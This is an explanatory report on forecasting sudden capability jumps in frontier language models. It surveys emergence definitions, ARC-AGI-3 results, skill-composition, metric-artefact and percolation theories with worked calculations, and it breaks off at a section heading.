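# Forecasting abrupt capability jumps in frontier AI models from theories of skill composition

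## What counts as an abrupt capability jump, and what would it take to forecast one?

Large language models get better at most tasks gradually as developers train them for longer or make them larger. On some tasks, though, successive models do no better than guessing until a slightly larger or newer one does well. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. Emergent abilities matter for safety because developers and governments can hardly prepare for an ability that nobody expected, and some that might emerge, such as finding and exploiting flaws in critical software, would be dangerous.

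One family of theories attributes the jumps to skill composition, where a model can't do a task that needs several skills at once until it is good enough at all of them. Most of the support comes from small models and artificial tasks. It is much less clear whether these theories help predict the next abilities of frontier models (the largest commercial models), or whether they help more than extrapolating from small models fine-tuned on the task or fitting trends across many existing models.

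### Training and measuring a language model

Most of a model's training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. An algorithm gradually improves these predictions by adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, and researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. The pretraining loss is the average error in the model's predictions.

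Loss falls smoothly with compute, following a power law in which each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the loss by roughly the same proportion. If going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOPs cut the loss by a tenth, going to 10²² would cut what remained by about a tenth again. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites curves of this kind that span more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore estimate the loss of a much larger model before training it.

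Developers cannot tell from the loss which tasks a model will be able to do, so researchers test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They can present a task through few-shot prompting, which means placing a few worked examples in the input without changing the model's parameters, or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Random guessing on a four-way multiple-choice test scores 25% on average, and any rise in performance is measured against this chance level.

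### The term "emergence"

Wei and colleagues gave "emergent" its current meaning in this field. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. When performance is plotted against scale, it stays flat near chance and then climbs. They adapted the idea from the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and it goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different".

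Wei and colleagues give arithmetic as one example. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. Scores for Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern but rose only at about 10²³. The emergence point, meaning the scale, loss or training step at which performance first rises above chance, therefore differed by a factor of four or five for the same task. Wei and colleagues say that it is not a fixed property of an ability and that better training data might lower it. It is even less consistent when scale is measured in parameters instead of compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as its earlier Gopher but took similar compute to train, and both beat chance on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

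CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper relies on both. Read literally, the definition would include an ability that grew slowly and steadily with model size. Later definitions add suddenness. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) defines emergent abilities as ones that appear abruptly at a certain scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar definition, along with the objection that the jumps are artefacts of the scoring metric.

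For forecasting, the useful definition of an abrupt jump is a rise from near-chance to useful performance over a small change in training, scale or model generation. This is narrower than Wei's definition.

### Training steps, scale and releases

Those last three words name different axes, and the evidence on each looks different.

A jump can happen over the steps of a single training run. Developers save copies of the model during the run, called checkpoints, and can test as many of them as they like. This is the cleanest setting for studying a jump because only the amount of training varies, and a researcher with a small model can do it with little compute.

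Wei's curves mostly plot performance against scale, where each point is a separate model and the points can lie far apart. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Google's PaLM model with 540 billion parameters did far better than the 62-billion version, which had used about a tenth of the compute. Google published no PaLM model between those sizes, so the improvement may have come all at once somewhere in that range or gradually across it.

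Jumps can also appear between successive frontier releases, which is where policymakers encounter the problem. A new release may combine different data, new training methods, a larger model and better tools, and developers often disclose little about any of them. A graph of capability across releases therefore effectively plots it against time.

A theory that holds on one of these axes may not hold on another. Some evidence links training steps to scale. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints from OpenLLaMA models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models of different sizes performed similarly when their pretraining loss was the same, so for those tasks, loss can serve as a proxy for both training time and size. Pretraining loss is a poor proxy across frontier releases,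 because developers now do much more training after pretraining, which can add abilities that pretraining loss doesn't reflect.

### A jump and a steady trend at the frontier

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest recent case on the release axis. It is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When it came out in March 2026, people with no preparation could solve all 135 environments, while the best frontier model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, revised its paper in April and put the best launch score at 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

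The next scores changed little at first. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July newsletter essay by Alberto, gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and then 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2% the same month. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Scores had risen from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six months.

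Broader measures show no such jump. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 on that index and GPT-6 Astra at 166, a difference of four points, while the ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 55 percentage points between the same two models. In September 2026, Epoch estimated the trend since late 2024 at 14 index points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra averages about 15 or 16 a year. Individual index scores are slightly uncertain. Lee puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, whereas Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 166 in October.

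By November, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own office.

If dozens of tasks each jump abruptly at a different time, an index that combines them can still rise smoothly. An analyst could predict next year's index value fairly well and still have no idea which task would jump next.

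It is harder to tell how much of the ARC-AGI-3 rise reflects a sudden gain in ability. The scoring rule squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that needs ten times as many actions as a person earns 1% on a level, and one that needs twice as many earns 25%. Steady gains in efficiency would therefore look like a late surge. But the scoring rule probably explains only part of the rise, because ARC Prize describes the behaviour of frontier models as closer to binary. Once a model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

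The harness also has a large effect on the score. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model keeps. On the same day, ARC Prize reported 99.9% for Astra on its Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The gap between these scores is not progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely people compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison itself.

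OpenAI had raised the same issue in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% with two settings enabled, compared with its official score of 7.8%. That would be nearly a fivefold gain, but OpenAI's own account is titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so the two scores probably do not come from matching tests.

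The same caution applies to the newest result. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) records that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A day later, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Its predecessor had already scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, so the 100% would have to come from the Standard harness to extend the series that runs from 0.50% to 62.7%.

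Another possible explanation for a jump between releases is that developers trained for the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private benchmark of similar puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This evidence is suggestive at best, since nobody outside Anthropic knows what the training data contained.

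### What a forecast has to contain

Alberto's July essay includes a forecast of sorts: extend the line on the chart, and models will saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. Was he right? On the Provider Adapter harness it happened within about two months. On the Standard harness, 62.7% is a long way from saturation. The remark was casual and it would be unfair to hold him to it, but it shows how a forecast can be impossible to score even after the results are in. A forecast that someone could score needs:

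- A named task and a threshold, with the test conditions fixed. Astra's score on the Standard harness alone ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum setting.
- A date or a scale at which performance will cross the threshold. A developer in the middle of a training run may want the answer as a loss or an amount of compute. A government wants a date, and getting from one to the other takes a second forecast, about how quickly developers will scale up.
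- An interval with a probability attached. Snell and colleagues aim for a calibrated probability distribution over all the points at which emergence might occur. Calibration means that intervals claiming 80% confidence contain the true point about 80% of the time.
- A lead, which is how far ahead of the jump the forecast comes, in steps, compute or time. In their best cases Snell and colleagues predicted emergence using models with a quarter of the compute that it required.
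- A false-alarm rate, which is how often the method announces a jump that never comes.

The false-alarm rate is the easiest of these to leave out, because measuring it requires forecasts for tasks where performance stayed flat as well as tasks where it jumped. Snell and colleagues validated their method on four benchmarks where larger open models already scored above chance, so they could measure errors in timing but not false alarms. Wei and colleagues called the dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models scored at chance "prime candidates for future emergence". That may well have been true, but they gave no dates, so no result could have counted against it.

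Some forecasters have met several of these conditions. CSET describes Steinhardt's real-money competitions, in which people predicted benchmark scores a year ahead. The 2021 forecasts badly underestimated the 2022 results, but the 2022 forecasts were much more accurate for 2023. Two rounds are too few to establish calibration. CSET also stresses that all such exercises miss abilities nobody thought to test.

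### Forecasting before a task leaves chance

Once some models score above chance on a task, prediction is comparatively easy because their scores show a trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues describe forecasts in this regime as highly accurate. Forecasting is harder from pre-emergence models, which all still perform at about chance. Their scores are nearly identical, which is as consistent with a jump in the next model as with no jump ever.

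A flat scaling curve can be misleading, as results on the Word in Context benchmark show. GPT-3 stayed at chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be to blame. PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design at a larger scale.

The jump on ARC-AGI-3 was hard to forecast in the spring of 2026. In April the record score was 0.50%, and the newest OpenAI model had scored slightly below that. By July forecasters had a trend to extrapolate, but the jump had already begun. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people, even on games they could solve. In September, on the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

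Models from before a capability jump provide some information about it. Wei and colleagues examined six BIG-Bench tasks on which small models scored near chance and found that the models' loss on the correct answers was already improving with scale. They could not use this to predict when the scores would rise. To do that, a forecaster needs some account of what the models still lack. Composition theory's account is that they are still weak at one of the skills the task combines.

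## Why would combining skills make performance rise suddenly?

Suppose a task takes five skills, and a mistake in any one of them spoils the result. A model that gets each skill right half the time completes the task only about 3% of the time, because 0.5⁵ is roughly 0.03. At 70% on each skill it succeeds 17% of the time, and at 90% it succeeds 59% of the time. The skills improve steadily, but someone who counts only finished tasks sees almost nothing at first and then a steep rise.

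The product rule estimates the success rate on a composite task by multiplying the success rates of its atomic skills (the abilities that a theory or experiment treats as single units). It is exact only if the skills fail independently. If a model tends to fail at all of them on the same hard examples, its success rate on the composite task will be higher than the product. The rule also assumes that a model with all the skills can use them together.

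Under the product rule, the weakest skill has the most influence. With four skills at 95% and the fifth at 10%, the product is 8%. Perfecting the four strong skills would raise it only to 10%, but raising the weak one to 95% would bring it to 77%. Multiplicative emergence is the hypothesis that some abrupt jumps happen when the last weak skill catches up with the others.

### An experiment with coloured shapes

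Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, proposed the hypothesis after studying how a diffusion model learns. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Public diffusion models can combine some ideas that never appeared together in their training data but fail to combine others, for no obvious reason. For example, Stable Diffusion could draw lizards in new colours, but when asked for a panda in a new colour, it changed the background or the lighting instead. Because it is hard to know what is in such a model's training data, the researchers built a much smaller setting in which they controlled everything.

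Each picture was 28 pixels square and showed a single shape, which was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. These three attributes give eight kinds of object, which the researchers call concept classes and label with three binary digits, so that 000 is a large red circle. The classes sit at the corners of a cube, called the concept graph, whose edges join classes that differ in one attribute. The concept distance between two classes is the number of attributes in which they differ. The model received the digits instead of a written description, so the researchers could rule out misunderstood language as the cause of any failure.

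The model was trained on 5,000 pictures from only four of the classes: the large red circle, and the three classes that differ from it in one attribute (large red triangle, large blue circle and small red circle). These four classes include every attribute the model needs, and the remaining four test whether it can combine them. Three of those are at distance 1 from the nearest trained class, and the small blue triangle is at distance 2. The paper's written list of training classes gives the small circle as blue, but the paper's distances are only correct if that circle is red.

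The researchers trained three simple classifiers, one for each attribute, to score the pictures. The classifiers made no errors on test pictures from the original dataset. After every epoch (a full pass through the training data), the diffusion model generated 50 pictures of each class. A picture counted as correct only if all three attributes matched the request.

The model learned the trained classes first. By the fourth epoch it could draw rough shapes and sizes, but until about the tenth it drew mostly in red, the majority colour in its training data. Around epoch 20 it learned to draw blue objects at distance 1, and at about epoch 40 it suddenly learned to draw the small blue triangle. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth attribute, the model again mastered new combinations in order of distance, from 1 to 3.

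### The late colour skill

Okawa and colleagues scored the model's attempts to draw the small blue triangle with a multiplicative score, which required shape, colour and size all to be right, and an additive score, which gave credit for each attribute separately. The additive score rose smoothly, while the multiplicative score stayed low for most of the run and then rose sharply. They call the smooth curve deceptive because it suggests steady progress even while the model still cannot draw the triangle correctly.

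The results for the separate attributes explain the difference. The model did not reliably change the colour until the final stage of training, so its earlier progress on shape and size barely raised the multiplicative score. The bottleneck was colour for the blue objects but shape for the small red triangle.

This supports only part of the hypothesis. When two of three factors are close to 1, their product is about equal to the third, so the curve for the whole picture late in training is nearly the same as the curve for colour. Multiplication explains why the small blue triangle came late, but not why the model learned the colour so abruptly.

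The model also didn't always learn to combine the attributes. The researchers repeated the experiment with two mirror images of the original arrangement of training classes. The model drew every class correctly in one, but in the other it kept drawing triangles for two classes that should have been circles, even though the training data again covered every attribute.

A test on photographs partly replicated this result. Okawa and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 15,000 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the three attributes. Combinations at distance 1 again generally improved before the one at distance 2. But one combination at distance 1 improved even before the trained classes, which the researchers attribute to the dataset having more women than men. Accuracy also fell short of 100% for some classes. The researchers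 attribute this to limited training time, but their classifiers may have contributed, since they were right only 96%, 86% and 95% of the time on real photographs. If the classifiers' errors were independent, even flawless pictures would have scored about 78%.

Okawa and colleagues warn against applying any of this directly to large models. They compare their work on shapes to neuroscience research on mice and fruit flies, which suggests hypotheses about the human brain but can't settle a medical question. That caution seems right. The experiment shows that a jump can arise from a late bottleneck in a model with three known skills, but nobody has a comparable list of skills for a frontier model.

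### A toy model of the jump

The same paper reduces the hypothesis to coin flips. Suppose a composite task needs n atomic skills, and at each training step the model has a probability p of learning any given skill it still lacks. The probability that it lacks the skill after t steps is (1 − p)ᵗ, so the probability that it has learned it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. The model can do the composite task once it has all n skills. If it learns them independently, the probabilities multiply:

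P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

To find the critical time t*, when P reaches a chosen threshold P*, take the nth root of both sides and solve for t:

t* = log(1 − P*^(1/n)) / log(1 − p), rounded up to a whole step.

The derivation assumes that skills are independent, that the model learns all of them at the same rate and that it never forgets one. As with the product rule, it also assumes that combining the skills takes no further learning. With p = 0.05, the formula gives these values:

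| Skills needed (n) | Step at which P reaches 50% (t*) | Steps from 10% to 90% | Step at 90% divided by step at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 43 | 22 |
| 2 | 24 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 36 | 55 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 49 | 58 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 62 | 59 | 2.5 |

Each doubling of n, the number of skills combined, delays the jump by only 10 to 13 steps, because the time of the jump, t*, grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Okawa and colleagues conclude that a model that keeps learning atomic skills should go through an explosion of capabilities. For example, sixteen skills make 120 pairs and 1,820 groups of four, and in the toy model the groups of four lag only 12 steps behind the pairs.

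They also describe the rise as much sharper for tasks that combine more skills, but whether that is true depends on the axis. In training steps, the climb from 10% to 90% gets slightly longer, from 43 steps for one skill to 59 for sixteen. The wait before the climb grows more. At step 20, the probability of having a single skill is 64%, while the probability of having all sixteen is below 0.1%.

The jump looks sharp on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. With one skill, reaching the 90% point takes about 22 times as many steps as reaching the 10% point. With sixteen skills it takes 2.5 times as many, so the rise is less than a third as wide on a logarithmic axis. Researchers usually plot scaling curves against compute on this kind of axis. If the toy model held for compute as well as for steps, a developer that scales up tenfold between models could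 go from almost certain failure to almost certain success in one generation.

The toy model's curve is also an average over many training runs. In any one run, each skill is either absent or present, and the composite ability appears as soon as the model acquires the last skill. A real diffusion model's skills improve gradually, so the resemblance Okawa and colleagues see between the toy curve and their measured curves is weaker than it looks.

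The equal-rates assumption matters most for forecasting. If the model learns one of eight skills ten times more slowly than the rest, with a probability of 0.005 per step, the 50% point moves from step 49 to step 140. The rise also becomes more gradual, because the 90% point comes at about ten times the step count of the 10% point, compared with three times when the rates are equal. A bottleneck therefore delays the jump and spreads it out in the toy model, whereas in the shapes experiment the ability held back by a bottleneck arrived suddenly. The forecast is much less sensitive to the number of skills than to their learning rates. Mistaking eight skills for sixteen shifts the forecast by 13 steps, while misjudging the learning rate by a factor of two roughly doubles or halves it.

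The toy model also rules out forgetting. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) analyzes a simplified version of the shapes task theoretically and predicts a test loss that falls, rises and falls again, possibly several times. A model might therefore get closer to drawing a new combination, drift away from it and then return.

### The objection that jumps come from the metric

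In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) use the same multiplication to argue that many reported jumps come from the researchers' choice of metric. A language model produces tokens, which are words or fragments of words, one at a time. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability q of getting a single token right rises smoothly. But many benchmarks score answers by exact match, which gives credit only if every token is correct, so the score for an answer of L tokens is about qᴸ.

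On a five-digit answer with one token per digit, accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90% per digit give exact-match scores of 3%, 17% and 59%, the same figures as for five skills. But the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, so a plot of wrong digits would show no jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the curves became smooth. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models scored above chance. Small tests can miss this because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

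They found a similar pattern in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the model ranks the right option first and none otherwise. When they used the Brier score to regrade tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so small improvements change the score.

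Schaeffer and colleagues created an apparent jump by changing how they scored small models trained to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with model size. When the researchers gave credit only for getting every character in a group right, the same models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

Okawa and colleagues list this paper among concurrent work that makes similar claims to their own. Both accounts get a steep curve by multiplying several smooth ones, but the factors differ. In exact match, the factors are tokens in the answer, so a more lenient metric can give credit for the correct ones. Composition theory multiplies skills instead, and a missing skill may leave nothing to credit. If a model can't work out which calculation a word problem calls for, its digits will be wrong however good its arithmetic is. Edit distance on such problems would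 not show progress in arithmetic, but a separate arithmetic test would.

The objection is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues say that large language models may have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. They concede that the errors on different tokens are not independent. They also describe one hypothesis close to composition theory as very interesting, namely that larger models are more likely to have learned all the discrete subtasks a given task requires.

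### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

The choice of metric can't explain every sudden rise in performance. Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection that metrics create the apparent jumps, so they scored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit for text resembling the reference answer. All three tasks still looked emergent. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues later found in simulations that two such metrics, BLEU and a version of ROUGE, fall steeply when the error rate per token rises slightly.

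*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes that the jumps disappear, listing modular arithmetic, naming chemical elements and two translation tasks as cases where they remain. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for emergence, which divides the total rise in performance by the typical step from one model to the next. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5 on that statistic, too low to count as emergent, even though the last step is clearly a jump.

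*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides the best evidence. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same data and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight, performance improved from the start as pretraining loss fell. The other four were the MMLU exam, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems. On these, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

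For the two exams, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave the correct answer, and the threshold stayed where it was. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they point out that this need not mean the model had become better at answering the questions. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75. A model that guesses but gives one option a high probability scores higher, which is worse, so it can improve its score just by spreading its probability more evenly. On both exams, scores were no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. A smooth Brier curve may therefore hide a real threshold, which is a reason for some caution about the LaMDA result.

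Snell and colleagues likewise found that emergence on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, remained when they scored models by probability. But emergence in these studies often means that performance starts to improve after a flat stretch, not that it jumps. Du and colleagues report that performance climbs gradually once the loss is below 2.2. Their result shows that a flat stretch can be real, which matters when forecasting from models that are still on it, but it is not evidence that the rise is abrupt. The 2.2 threshold also doesn't carry over to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

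Some of the flat stretch may come from a bottleneck skill. To do well on MMLU, a model needs both knowledge and the ability to answer in the multiple-choice format. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They erased the last part of a half-billion-parameter model from the open Qwen2.5 family and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the erased parameters.

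When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero, which is worse than guessing, because the models didn't give valid answers. At 10%, some runs stayed near zero while others scored 25% or more, and the better runs in this second cluster combined the format with some recovered knowledge. Above 20%, every run scored roughly at chance or better. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the answers, which is a continuous measure. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format consistently from the same 10% mixture.

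Multiple-choice format can't fully explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found. GSM8K doesn't use multiple choice, yet its threshold was also about 2.2. RACE, a reading test with a multiple-choice format much like MMLU's, showed no threshold. They suspect that difficulty explains the threshold, since the four benchmarks that have one require broader knowledge or several steps of reasoning. This explanation fits composition theory, but it remains a guess because they did not measure the component skills.

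Zhao and colleagues also suggest why the timing of even a real jump might be hard to predict. In a second experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. Over a range of sizes, some runs learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and others did not. The share of successful runs mostly grew gradually with size, but a curve drawn from one run per size could jump from failure to success between one size and the next. Developers can rarely afford to train a frontier model more than once. If large models vary in the same way, a forecaster could at best give the probability that the next run will produce a model with the ability.

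### Tasks that need a complete result

Snell and colleagues reply that in many settings that matter to developers and policymakers, the outcome of interest is all or nothing. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an attack that completes nine of its ten steps may achieve nothing. Someone preparing for such attacks needs to forecast the sudden rise in completed attacks, even if a partial-credit score would have risen smoothly.

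A smooth score would still be useful for forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for predicting the effects of scale, or much larger tests when exact match is the only suitable metric. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) takes the second approach, with a method to measure success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect. However, for tasks that displayed emergence, the researchers fitted curves to existing scores and did not predict new ones. They also propose a cause for the accelerating improvement but describe their own check of it as superficial.

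For a composite task, the forecaster also has to convert progress on the parts into success on the whole. This is fairly easy for exact match, because the parts are the tokens of a known answer. When the parts are skills, the forecaster must first work out which skills the task needs and find a test for each. If the forecaster left out the bottleneck skill, the forecast would be too early, even if the other measurements were accurate.

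## Can theories of linked skills say at what scale a jump will come?

Some theories treat skills, or the facts behind them, as a network, whereas the product rule treats skills as a list. In the network theories, performance depends on how densely the items are linked, and some of these theories give a formula for the density or the scale at which performance should start to rise. A forecaster can use such a formula only if someone can measure its inputs.

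### A threshold in an artificial language

Percolation theory, a branch of physics, describes how small clusters in a network join as links appear at random. When the links reach a density called the percolation threshold, the clusters start to merge into one large cluster. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* to explain how a small language model learned an artificial language.

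The language had a grammar, 900 entities (its nouns) and 18,000 properties, spread evenly over ten classes. An entity could take properties only from its own class, much as a man can walk but a telephone can't. The training sentences showed only 15% of the permitted pairings, so the model had to infer the rest. It learned to write sentences freely, to unscramble shuffled sentences and to write sentences using given words.

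The model learned in three phases, starting with the grammar, which took roughly 100 training steps. In the second phase, at about 1,000 steps, it went from almost always mismatching subjects, verbs and objects to almost always matching them correctly, and its scores on the other two tasks jumped soon afterwards. But when it described an entity, it still chose a valid property only slightly more than 10% of the time, which is chance level with ten classes. That figure began to rise in the third phase, thousands of steps later, and reached 30 to 35%. Lubana and colleagues calculate that memorised pairings could account for 20% at best, so the model must have been inferring pairings it had never seen.

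They use percolation to explain the third phase. Suppose the training sentences link "man" to both "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" to "walk". A path then runs from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic", so the model can infer that a lawyer may be stoic. "Telephone" is linked only to "ring", and no path joins it to the others. Once one large cluster covers much of a class, the model can infer most of the pairings in that class.

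The threshold follows from a short calculation. Call the number of entities |E|, the number of properties |K| and the fraction of all possible pairings that the model has learned p. An entity has links to p|K| properties on average, and each of those leads on to about p|E| entities. A round trip therefore multiplies the number of entities reached by p²|E||K|. If this is below 1, the chain dies out and clusters stay small. If it is above 1, the chain keeps growing. The threshold is the point where it equals 1:

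p = 1/√(|E||K|), which corresponds to √(|E||K|) links.

With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, that is about 4,025 links out of 16.2 million possible pairings, or 0.025%. The ten classes don't change the total, because each needs about 402 links of its own.

### How well the threshold matched the experiment

If the model meets new pairings at a steady rate, the step at which the third phase starts should grow in proportion to √|K|, where |K| is the number of properties. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800, a factor of 2.6, so the delay should grow by a factor of 1.6. When they divided the step counts by √|K|, the curves for description accuracy from different runs turned upwards at the same place. This held when they doubled the number of entities or cut the number of classes to two. However, the range is narrow, and the researchers judged the fit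 by eye. On one related measure, they thought any exponent between 0.5 and 1 might fit before settling on a value close to 0.5.

The formula did much worse on unscrambling. For sentences that describe an entity, the emergence point grew with |K| to the power of 1.5, so the delay over the same range grew by a factor of about 4.2 instead of 1.6. With 1,800 entities the exponent was closer to 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation, but they suspect the model was also learning other mechanisms the task needs. The poor fit matters because people would want to forecast tasks like unscrambling, on which large language models have shown sudden gains.

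The experiment tested how the emergence point shifts, not where it lies. Each training step used 128 sentences, about a quarter of them descriptions, so the model would have seen 4,025 pairings within roughly 130 steps, but the third phase started far later. The model probably has to see a pairing several times before it learns the link, and the formula doesn't include that number. A developer could get around this by finding the emergence point in one small run and using the formula only to scale it up.

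The percolation model also does not account for the most abrupt change in the experiment, a jump at about 1,000 steps that came at the same time however many properties the language had. The third phase was only a change of slope, after which accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of training time. Percolation theory suggests this change should be gradual, because the large cluster starts from almost nothing at the threshold and grows in proportion to the distance above it. The formula therefore gives an emergence point without predicting an abrupt jump.

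This theory would be hard to apply to a frontier model. Nobody has counted the entities and properties in web text, or the links a model has learned between them. Real links are also far from random, since common words occur with almost everything. Lubana and colleagues derive a more general formula that allows for this, in which a few heavily linked items lower the threshold. The theory also assumes that a model can follow a path of any length, which seems doubtful. They propose looking for similar structures in the checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, but leave this to future work.

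### Doubling the number of skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) starts from the pretraining loss, which developers already track. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect model couldn't predict every next word with certainty. The rest is the excess loss. According to a scaling law fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, making both the model and its training data ten times larger cuts the excess loss roughly in half.

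The theory connects excess loss to skills through a network that links each short text to the k skills a reader needs to understand it. A model's competence at a skill is the share of that skill's texts on which it answers comprehension questions correctly, and its competence at a group of skills is the corresponding share for texts that need the whole group. Arora and Goyal assume that errors on these questions closely follow the excess loss.

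Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, and a tenfold scale-up reduces this to 5%. If the texts are joined in pairs, the larger model makes mistakes on at most 10% of the pairs, the same rate as the smaller model on single texts. If each text needs k skills, each joined text needs 2k, which can be counted as k pairs of skills. Whatever Arora and Goyal could prove about single skills at the smaller scale therefore also holds for pairs of skills at the larger scale. Another tenfold scale-up extends it to groups of four, and so on, up to groups of k.

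The product rule gives almost the same answer. The table assumes that a model starts at 80% on every skill and that each tenfold scale-up halves its error rate.

| Model and data size | Success on each skill | Success on 5 skills together | On 10 skills | On 20 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 10× | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 100× | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 1,000× | 97.5% | 88% | 78% | 60% |

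A model that successfully combines five skills a third of the time can combine ten about as often after one scale-up, and twenty after a second.

Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data, so scaling both up tenfold takes about a hundred times the compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, the number of skills would double about every three years, or faster if training algorithms also improved.

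### The random-mixing assumption

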